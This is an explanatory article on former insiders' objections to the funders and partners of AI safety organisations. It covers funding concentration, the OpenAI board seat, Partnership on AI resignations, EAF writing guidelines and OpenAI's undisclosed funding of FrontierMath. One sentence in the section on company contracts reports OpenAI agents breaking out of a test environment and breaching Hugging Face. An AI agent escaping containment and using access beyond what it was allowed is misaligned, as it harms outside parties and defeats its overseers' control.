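# Former insiders' public objections to the funders and partners of AI safety organisations

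## Who pays AI safety organisations, and what counts as a public objection

AI safety organisations are groups whose stated purpose includes reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Many are research nonprofits. Others are advocacy groups, membership bodies, or evaluators, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. A few are AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic with a safety mission of its own. A handful of donors supply most of the field's money, and many organisations also need the cooperation of the companies whose products worry them. People who have worked for or belonged to one of these organisations sometimes publicly object to its funders or partners.

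### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety organisations. Most of the money it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

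Manifund, a platform where donors fund publicly posted projects, keeps a running estimate for the rest of the field. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who or what is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
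| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Several funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
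| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | about $33m | Mixed |

The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion. Coefficient supplies 54% of that, and the top three funders supply 78%. Coefficient's share was higher in 2025, at around 70%.

These percentages are rough. Many entries are best guesses, and some dollars are counted twice because some of the funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient exceeds Coefficient's own, probably because Manifund also counts a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is one of the less certain figures. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list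 of them. Funding is slightly more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by institution, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

Some organisations depend on one donor much more than the field as a whole does. Resolution, a new group that researches how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, opened with a $160 million grant from Coefficient. In *Announcing our USD160m grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution calls Coefficient its "sole funder to start" and hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, by contrast, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its 2025 commitments came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a university research centre and a fund that AI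 companies support. Losing Coefficient would presumably hurt FAR.AI but force Resolution to close, and that difference bears on whether a public dispute can shift donations at all.

Small donors have fewer options. Coefficient looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds start at $100,000. Someone with less can pick a project on Manifund or give to the Transformative AI Fund. That fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, whose grants had already dropped from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. Manifund expects that it and the Transformative AI Fund will together distribute about $12 million in 2026, well under 1% of the total. That excludes gifts made directly to organisations, which nobody seems to have added up.

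AI companies give some cash. In 2023 they set up an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+" through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though the fund now appears to be winding down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of a research fund of more than £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. But much of the companies' support is in kind. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety of AI agents. The evaluator METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", the units of text by which companies bill for the use of their models.

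AI companies also bring in safety organisations for specific jobs. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in METR and the research nonprofit Redwood Research. A Redwood scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). The $36m grant in the title came from Coefficient.

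A newer source, and potentially a far larger one, is wealth in AI company shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and has the power to appoint the company's board, as Olson explained in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). So a leading funder of AI safety work also controls one of the companies that such work examines. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out where the charitable money stands:

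- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares, three for one for longer-serving employees.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic told investors that these pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

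Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety organisations. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, and the co-founders have not decided on recipients.

Even the older money has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and a spokesperson said that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Coefficient itself sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. It gives the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, under an arrangement described in the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). According to Manifund, Coefficient says it does this to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the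 companies that policy would affect. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so the budget for checking AI companies would shrink if share prices fell. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, raises the same worry from inside the field in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), where he suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. The argument applies more to future funding than to money already spent, since Coefficient has so far drawn mostly on a Facebook fortune, though Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI models.

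Investors matter mainly to the AI companies. OpenAI took in about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). In 2019 it restructured as a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit board to raise more. Anthropic's share sale brought in $81.3 billion, about 44 times the 2026 total in the table above. Investors sometimes make offers to nonprofits too. A venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a small nonprofit lab, if it gave up its charitable status. Its leaders refused, though they were running it on less than $3 million a year.

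Governments pay for some of the work. METR counts the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In the United States, a joint programme of two federal research agencies offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year. Berger thinks philanthropy has to build the expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because the government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Berger told Smith that groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

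### Kinds of partnership

An organisation can have close ties to a company without taking its money. Among evaluators, these ties most often come from testing. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Such work depends on access that the company grants and could withdraw, so organisations write rules for it.

Joint campaigns are a second kind of tie. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards. The two want some of the same laws, and Anthropic pays the group to argue for them. Canelakes classifies this as policy spending, not charity.

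Membership bodies bring companies, nonprofits and officials together. METR belongs to a consortium on AI safety convened by the US standards agency NIST, while the Frontier Model Forum is the AI companies' own membership body. Finally, supply contracts make an AI company's customers its partners. When a company with a safety mission supplies its models to a defence ministry, for example, employees may object to how the ministry will use them.

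### What counts as a public objection

A public objection here is a signed or attributable statement, which anyone can access, in which an insider opposes a particular choice by the organisation. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or member. A former insider is one who has left.

If a researcher resigns from an evaluator and publishes a letter saying that the evaluator should never have agreed to work with a named AI company, the letter counts as a public objection. The researcher is a former insider, the letter is signed and public, and it criticises a decision that the evaluator could have made differently.

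Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and posts a warning that AI is advancing faster than society can adapt. The warning does not count as a public objection, however sincere it is and even if it gets far more attention than the researcher's letter, because it doesn't oppose a particular choice the employer made. It would count if the engineer had added that the company should have turned down a certain investor.

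Criticism from outsiders does not count either, even when it is right, because outsiders lack the view from inside the organisation that makes an insider's objection distinctive. In September 2026, after what Bass calls an audit of Anthropic's finances, Bass (2026) attacked METR's funding in a long post on the social network X, claiming that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Taken literally, this contradicts METR's own account that it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Bass also argues indirectly that METR's donors depend on a fortune in Anthropic stock. This claim of a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could reasonably be expected to sway a judgement, whether or not it does, is harder to dismiss. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, but it does name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz now helps to fund.

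### Exit, voice and the weight of an insider's word

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or speak up to change things, which he called voice. When leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps some of them there longer, which gives voice more time to work.

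Hirschman also saw that people cannot completely leave some things. An official who resigns over a country's foreign policy still has to live with that policy, and so has reason to keep arguing from outside. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who believes that an employer's tie to an AI company makes a disaster more likely gets no protection from that disaster by quitting. Many former insiders therefore use exit and voice together.

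Former insiders' criticism can deserve extra weight because of what they know. A former employee may have read the contract, or sat in the meeting where colleagues softened a finding. Former insiders also usually believe their complaints, because they risk a lot by making them public. They may lose shares, references or friends, and some have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promise not to criticise the employer. In a field where one grantmaker supplies more than half the money, a critic of that grantmaker may also have fewer places to work next.

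Former insiders may believe their objections and still be wrong. Someone who lost an argument, or a job, can mistake an ordinary disagreement for bad faith. A researcher on one team seldom sees the negotiations with donors, and a former insider's knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. A critic who has since joined a competitor may also benefit from objecting. People who left content mostly don't write letters about it, so the published record leans towards the unhappy. It helps to ask what the critic was in a position to see, and whether any document supports the objection.

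### The objections and the reply

Insiders have made four main objections to funders and partners:

- Funders and partners bend an organisation's judgement, even when nobody sets out to bend it.
- People who contributed their work or their names did not know who was paying.
- Leaders turned money that donors gave for safety to some other purpose.
- An organisation should refuse certain partners and certain revenue, whatever good the money could do.

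The organisations mainly reply that the work needs this money and access, and that disclosure and firm rules can protect their independence, meaning their ability to reach and publish conclusions a funder or partner would dislike.

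## The objection that funders and partners bend an organisation's judgement

Critics who raise this objection seldom accuse anyone of taking a bribe. Their claim is that an honest organisation can come to see things the way its funders or partners do. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The organisation depends on a funder or partner for something it would struggle to replace, such as money, access or standing.
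2. That dependence changes what it studies, what it says or what it leaves unsaid.
3. Its good name then protects the funder or partner, because outsiders assume that careful people have looked and approved.
4. So it should refuse the tie, or end it.

Critics of AI safety funding have borrowed the word "capture" from political science, where it describes a similar process in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

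The change in the second step can happen through direct pressure, self-censorship or selection. Under direct pressure, a funder asks for a change or lets a grantee know that money depends on one. This leaves traces, such as emails and edited drafts, so a former insider can sometimes prove it. Under self-censorship, the funder doesn't ask for anything. A researcher guesses that a finding would upset the funder and picks another topic, leaving no record of the paper they would have written. Under selection, the funder backs people who already agree with it and those who disagree run short of money, so nobody has to change what they say.

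A rule that lets researchers publish whatever they find would stop most direct pressure, and perhaps some self-censorship, but it would not affect who gets the grant. Selection is also the hardest of the three to call a fault, since every donor pays for work it believes in. All three are harder to spot when outsiders don't know who is paying, as when OpenAI quietly funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

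### The OpenAI board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and that the case for the grant depended on it.

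Open Philanthropy reasoned roughly that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk, so someone who cared about safety should be involved there. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

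Ben Hoffman, who attacked the grant in a series of blog posts that spring, had worked at GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, but said he had no inside knowledge of this grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it did, a second credible laboratory would push DeepMind to rush, and openly published results would help less careful groups catch up. If it didn't, OpenAI would still draw money, talent and attention away from the groups working on the real problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four of those groups combined.

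OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of its expected endowment. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that nobody sells a board seat for a sum that barely matters to them, so OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. In the comments, he worried that a donor who came to the subject a year later would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its safety work and that its other safety grantees had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, and would mistake their silence for consensus.

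Hoffman's other complaint, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, was about judgement. A donor choosing among charities claims only to know better than other donors, but buying control of an organisation means claiming to know better than the people who run it. Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy had no track record of results to support this larger claim. He pointed to a footnote on its own grant page, where it explained that it disliked being a grantee's main funder because the grantee might become "dependent on us and accountable primarily to us". He found the ties of household and family worrying in the absence of a compelling case for the grant, but they were not his central objection. He conceded that Karnofsky had engaged seriously with the arguments about AI risk, that Open Philanthropy was right to doubt that openness was always safe, and that insiders might know things he didn't.

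Some readers thought Hoffman saw social manoeuvring everywhere. One commenter, who disclosed a friendship with someone who linked the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement when it had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another objection in the same discussion was that a $1 billion pledge does not mean the money is in the bank. Hoffman answered that either the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, and Open Philanthropy was helping a dangerous organisation to grow, or it was small, and Open Philanthropy was lending its name.

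The objection about the pledge turned out to be right. OpenAI took in only about $137 million in donations in its first four years. If that total includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it, about seven times the share Hoffman assumed. This greatly weakens the inference that, because the price was suspiciously low, reputation was a hidden part of the deal. Hoffman's dilemma still holds, but it now supports the complaint that the grant sped OpenAI up rather than the objection about capture.

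Open Philanthropy does not seem to have answered Hoffman directly. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later discussion on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), a commenter says that OpenAI's Sam Altman wasn't selling a seat to raise money, and that the attitude was closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?" The commenter credits Karnofsky with making room for safety and governance on the board, and adds that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. That is a fair point, but it leaves open whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which was the question Open Philanthropy had set itself in 2017. The arrangement ended in 2021 because of a personal tie that Hoffman had treated as a side issue. Karnofsky left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela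 Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic.

### Two members of the Partnership on AI

Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 so that companies, universities and nonprofits could work out good practice together, and the MIT Media Lab joined. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate student researcher at the lab, described how this collaboration had gone in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, which The Intercept published in December 2019. Ochigame had worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of the lab's director, Joichi Ito, and stopped in August 2019, immediately after Ito first apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. Ochigame's stated reason for writing was that Ito's role in shaping the field was a matter of public concern.

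In the article, Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid restrictive laws. On this account, a company can accept having no law, or one that requires technical fixes such as tests for bias, but will fight a law that bans a profitable product. Ochigame argued that academic work on making algorithms fairer steers everybody towards the technical fixes. Much of that work drew on a $27 million fund based at the Media Lab and a Harvard research centre. Most of the money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board.

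Ochigame's best evidence concerns a California bill to abolish cash bail and make more use of algorithms that score the risk of releasing someone before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on how the state should apply the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts shouldn't use these tools at all. The draft instead listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One colleague thought this would "validate" the tools by treating their problems as technical ones that better data could solve. Another wrote that neither MIT nor any nonprofit had any power in the Partnership, and that their membership mainly made it look legitimate.

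In December 2018 the group urged Ito to pull the Media Lab out of the Partnership. Ochigame argued that universities and nonprofits could achieve something only by leaving publicly and forming a rival alliance. The Media Lab stayed, although Ito privately agreed with much of the complaint. He wrote to a hedge fund manager, whom he saw as a potential funder, that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say".

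The Partnership made a small change to the final statement, adding that many experts believe no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession", and an easy one, because none of the big member companies sold such tools. That detail also weakens Ochigame's case somewhat. With no product to protect, the companies must have influenced the draft out of a general dislike of bans, if they influenced it at all. The staff may just have written what a divided membership could sign. A committee with such different members would probably water down everyone's position, whoever funded it.

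Ito and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. By Ochigame's account, Ito and Suleyman had discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Neither MIT nor the Partnership seems to have published a rebuttal. The Partnership's director had earlier told Congress that it was merely a resource for policymakers, however, and it describes itself as "not a lobbying organization". Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which disclosed this in the article. Taking a donor's money evidently doesn't always stop an organisation from publishing something awkward for that donor, though Omidyar was not Ochigame's main target.

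Access Now, a digital rights nonprofit, did what Ochigame had asked Ito to do. It resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year as a member, and published its letter. Access Now had joined to influence how companies behave, but found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and no sign that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted things the Partnership could not endorse, above all a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The letter thanks the Partnership for a good learning experience and accuses nobody of bad faith.

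Access Now and Ochigame both found that nonprofits had little say, and Access Now's resignation is cited as confirming Ochigame's account. It does so only in that respect. Access Now never claimed that membership had bent its own judgement. It still wanted the ban when it resigned, and this was a large part of why it left. In its resignation letter, it also didn't mention the worry that a nonprofit's name might shield the companies.

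In *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, Rebecca Finlay (2021), then the acting executive director, praised the year's "successes in consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration" and promised to renew the strategic plan in consultation with partners. Her letter, which the Partnership posted in shortened form four months after the resignation, does not mention Access Now or the place of civil society. The letter is hard to count as an answer, though its promise to consult partners on strategy is at least relevant.

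### A grant and a set of writing guidelines

The clearest written evidence that a funder set out to change what a grantee says comes from a smaller, lesser-known dispute. Simon Knutsson, who had earlier worked at GiveWell, was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent extreme suffering in the far future, including suffering that advanced AI might cause. In July 2019 the institute's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. That month an EAF director showed Knutsson two unpublished documents on how to write about the long-term future. EAF and the institute had written one of them. Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff members who investigated the grant, had written the other.

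EAF's guidelines discouraged writers from promoting the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce the risk of extreme suffering "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They also suggested works to cite for other views, including Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which defends something close to the opposite position. Knutsson (2019) says that the guidelines bound people whom EAF employed or funded, and that managers also pressed academics to follow them. He was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He protested, asked EAF to take his name off the institute's website, and published his account that October. He says that he does not have conclusive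 evidence for everything in it.

Knutsson then asked directly whether Open Philanthropy had made the grant conditional on the guidelines or encouraged EAF to keep quiet about pessimistic views. Open Philanthropy told him that it had nothing to add beyond its grant page, according to correspondence he published in November 2019. EAF's director first said that he couldn't share more and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging on the issue, according to Knutsson's record of that exchange (2019).

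In its grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations*, Open Philanthropy said it had felt "ambivalent" about the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) because speculative work about suffering could backfire unless people communicated it carefully. It said "a major purpose" of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. Open Philanthropy was therefore public about wanting to change what EAF emphasised, but it did not publish how it would do so.

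EAF later released the guidelines and defended them. Staff said that they were paired with Beckstead's, which asked more optimistic writers to take account of the risk of terrible futures. EAF's asked its own writers to present the best opposing arguments while still representing their own views honestly. Staff also said that gloomy talk about the value of the future might inspire somebody to violence. Knutsson doubts that this explanation was complete. Most people who discussed his essay in *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, a thread on the effective altruism forum, sided against him. Peter Hurford, for instance, thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world, and faulted Knutsson for not giving the people he accused a chance to reply before he published.

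Hurford's complaint about fairness seems right, but it doesn't answer the main objection. Within about a month, EAF accepted a large grant from a funder with a declared interest in how EAF wrote, and began asking researchers to write less about a view the funder considered risky. EAF's managers may have been persuaded on the merits. Knutsson's evidence can't show whether arguments or money led to the request, and the managers themselves might have found it hard to say how much each contributed.

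### How the four steps hold up

Dependence seems to matter less, or at least differently, than the first step assumes. Open Philanthropy wanted access to OpenAI and didn't need its money. Ochigame told Ito that the Media Lab could afford to leave the Partnership and had no excuse for timidity, because it had tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors. On Ochigame's account, the lab stayed because of Ito's relationships with executives and possible future donors, not because of any existing grant. Access Now needed very little from the Partnership and left after about a year.

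On the second step, the bail statement and the EAF guidelines are both evidence that a tie altered what people wrote, but each has an innocent explanation that fits nearly as well. The bail statement may have been a compromise among members, and the guidelines may reflect agreement on the merits. There is no documented self-censorship in any of these disputes. Knutsson thought that few people in these circles would speak up, because they feared losing jobs and grants. That is plausible in a field with one dominant funder, but it is one former insider's impression.

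The third step has the least evidence. Hoffman predicted that Open Philanthropy's name would make OpenAI look safe, and Ochigame's colleague believed that MIT's name did the same for the Partnership, but neither could point to a legislator or donor who had been swayed. Open Philanthropy, however, clearly believed that one organisation's reputation can benefit another, because it expected that working closely with a leading laboratory would, among other benefits, give work on AI risk more legitimacy. If safety researchers can gain standing from OpenAI, it would be odd if OpenAI could gain none from them.

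Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. Leaving a partnership removes a critical voice as well as a compromised one. Hoffman worried that "joining the bad guys to prevent their worst excesses" must often be a mistake, but in the same passage he brought up John Rabe and Oskar Schindler, who saved many lives from inside the Nazi party. Leaving can also make selection worse. When Access Now resigned, the Partnership lost a member that wanted outright bans, so its next consensus would have been a little easier for the companies to accept. Still, resigning may well have been right for Access Now, since it had other places to spend its time.

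### Donors with Anthropic shares

The 2026 version of the argument relies almost entirely on selection. People who worried about AI risk went to work at Anthropic, and the company's success made many of them rich. They will give some of their money to causes they believe in, including organisations that test, criticise and propose rules for AI companies. To a donor who has spent years at Anthropic, a group whose evaluations fit into the company's own safety policy will tend to look sensible, and a group that wants the company to stop will tend to look misguided. Over thousands of such decisions, the first kind of group grows while the second struggles, even if no one at Anthropic asks for anything. Bass's attack on METR was a cruder version of this argument.

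The sums involved make this objection urgent. If 1% of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged went to AI safety each year, that would be about $1.1 billion, or 60% of what Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026.

People who make this objection usually compare the funder to a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs. The drugs may be good and the scientists honest, but the institute will still find it harder to report a failure. They therefore argue that the donors' sincerity doesn't answer the objection.

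This objection has decent replies. Anthropic's staff disagree with one another, and some may well fund the company's critics. Their gifts would bias the field only if they favoured the same views on the whole, which is likely but not certain, given that the donors share colleagues, information and often advisers. They may also be good judges of which safety research is useful because they know the technology. Governments and older foundations can fund what these donors neglect. Some organisations already restrict such gifts, as METR does with its rule against gifts from the companies' employees, but a rule like this does less about money that arrives through a fund with many donors.

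Selection will be difficult to observe even after funding begins, because outsiders seldom learn why a group went unfunded. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, it recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for them. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an online thread about what Open Philanthropy did and didn't fund, a commenter replying to lukeprog said that people used to treat a missing recommendation as a judgement about cost-effectiveness, but that the relationship between the two bodies had since changed too much for this to be a sound inference. A group might go unfunded because the experts thought poorly of it, or because the donor had ruled out its kind of work.

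The argument about Anthropic's donors is a forecast for now, since many of the shares are still locked up. If it is right, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should see their income grow more slowly than the rest of the field once the giving starts. That result would be ambiguous, because donors might think those groups are less effective. There would be stronger evidence if a group lost previously satisfied donors after publishing a finding that hurt Anthropic.

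## The objection that contributors were not told who was paying

People who lend their work or their name to a project are entitled to know who is paying for it and who will use the result. Contributors who were not told would still have a complaint if the money had changed nothing and every test question and policy proposal were sound, because the project they took part in was not the one they had agreed to. Informed consent in medicine rests on the same idea. A patient who was not told the main risk of an operation has not really agreed to it, even if it goes well.

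To show that funding biased an organisation's work, a critic has to work out what it would have written without the money. That is why Simon Knutsson could not show whether arguments or a grant had led to the Effective Altruism Foundation's guidelines. It is usually easier to prove that contributors were not told who was paying, because emails and contracts show what they were told and when. The critic still has to show that the missing fact mattered, since no organisation can tell its contributors everything. A reasonable test is whether some contributors would have refused, or asked for different terms, if they had known.

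### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares AI models on a standard set of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best models of the time could solve about 2% of them.

A benchmark like this is only useful while its answers stay secret, because a model trained on them can score well without being better at mathematics. Epoch therefore had its contributors sign confidentiality agreements and keep the problems out of email and shared online editors. According to a critic's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it.

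In fact OpenAI had commissioned the problems. Epoch set out the terms after the story broke, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, where it gets the problems without the solutions.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
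- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly name OpenAI as the sponsor.
- Epoch was free to tell its contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

The wording suggests that the 50 held-out problems are among the 300, in which case OpenAI could see the solutions to the other 250, or 83% of the total. But Epoch was still finishing the held-out set when it published these terms, so OpenAI may earlier have had the solutions to all the problems that were ready.

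Epoch explained that good problems are expensive. It had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI offered technical expertise as well as money. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch also argued that industry sponsors make a benchmark more useful to the field. This is plausible, since companies are more likely to report scores on a test they helped set up.

### How the contributors found out

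Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the November launch. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December 2024, the day it presented a new model, o3, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. That day Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper with a line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. For six weeks the public thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and o3's score presumably impressed people more for that reason.

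In January 2025 someone writing as "Meemi" complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's money, even in December. Fortune (2025) described Meemi as an Epoch contractor. Meemi argued that people deciding whether to work on a benchmark should know if their work might be used to make AI more capable. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most said they weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

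Hong's report is second-hand and covers at most a tenth of the contributors, and "not sure" is weaker than "no". It is still the best evidence that who was paying mattered to contributors. The objection holds even if most of them would have taken part anyway, because anyone who would have refused has a complaint.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, who later co-founded the start-up Mechanize, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," Besiroglu wrote, especially with the mathematicians. Besiroglu also said the contract had stopped Epoch from naming the funder.

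Epoch AI's clarification weakens that excuse. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it didn't tell many of them that an AI company was involved. Epoch could have told them that at any time, and did tell a few. Perhaps the staff who recruited mathematicians hadn't dealt with OpenAI, and nobody had the job of passing the news on. Or perhaps Epoch worried that people would drop out. No public evidence settles this, and the answer matters more to how much Epoch is to blame than to whether the contributors had a fair choice.

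Besiroglu's apology misleadingly implied that Epoch already had a held-out set "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. But he believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately.

### Whether access to the problems mattered

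OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, though only verbally. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1.

Even if both statements are true, OpenAI could still have used the problems later without training on them. A company that holds the questions and answers can test dozens of experimental models whenever it likes, see which changes raise the score, and keep those changes. It would learn much less if Epoch held the answers and tested each finished model once. A mathematician who hoped that FrontierMath would warn the world about dangerous abilities could therefore have helped to create them. Even someone who thinks this risk is small, as some of Epoch's defenders did, can agree that the mathematician should have been the one to judge it.

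In Epoch's defence, the contributors were doing paid work, and plenty of people do paid work for clients whose names they never learn. Market researchers often keep the sponsor's name from the people they survey. OpenAI would also have got some benefit from FrontierMath whoever had paid for it, because Epoch always meant to test OpenAI's models and publish the scores. Contributors could have foreseen that benefit, but they could hardly have foreseen that an AI company would hold the solutions, when Epoch had told them not even to email the problems. Meemi also made the smaller point that many people will work for a nonprofit for less than they would ask of OpenAI.

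The Decoder judged that the secrecy did not undermine the benchmark's quality. That is a good answer to a charge of bias, but it doesn't help Epoch answer this objection, which does not depend on any flaw in the problems or scores.

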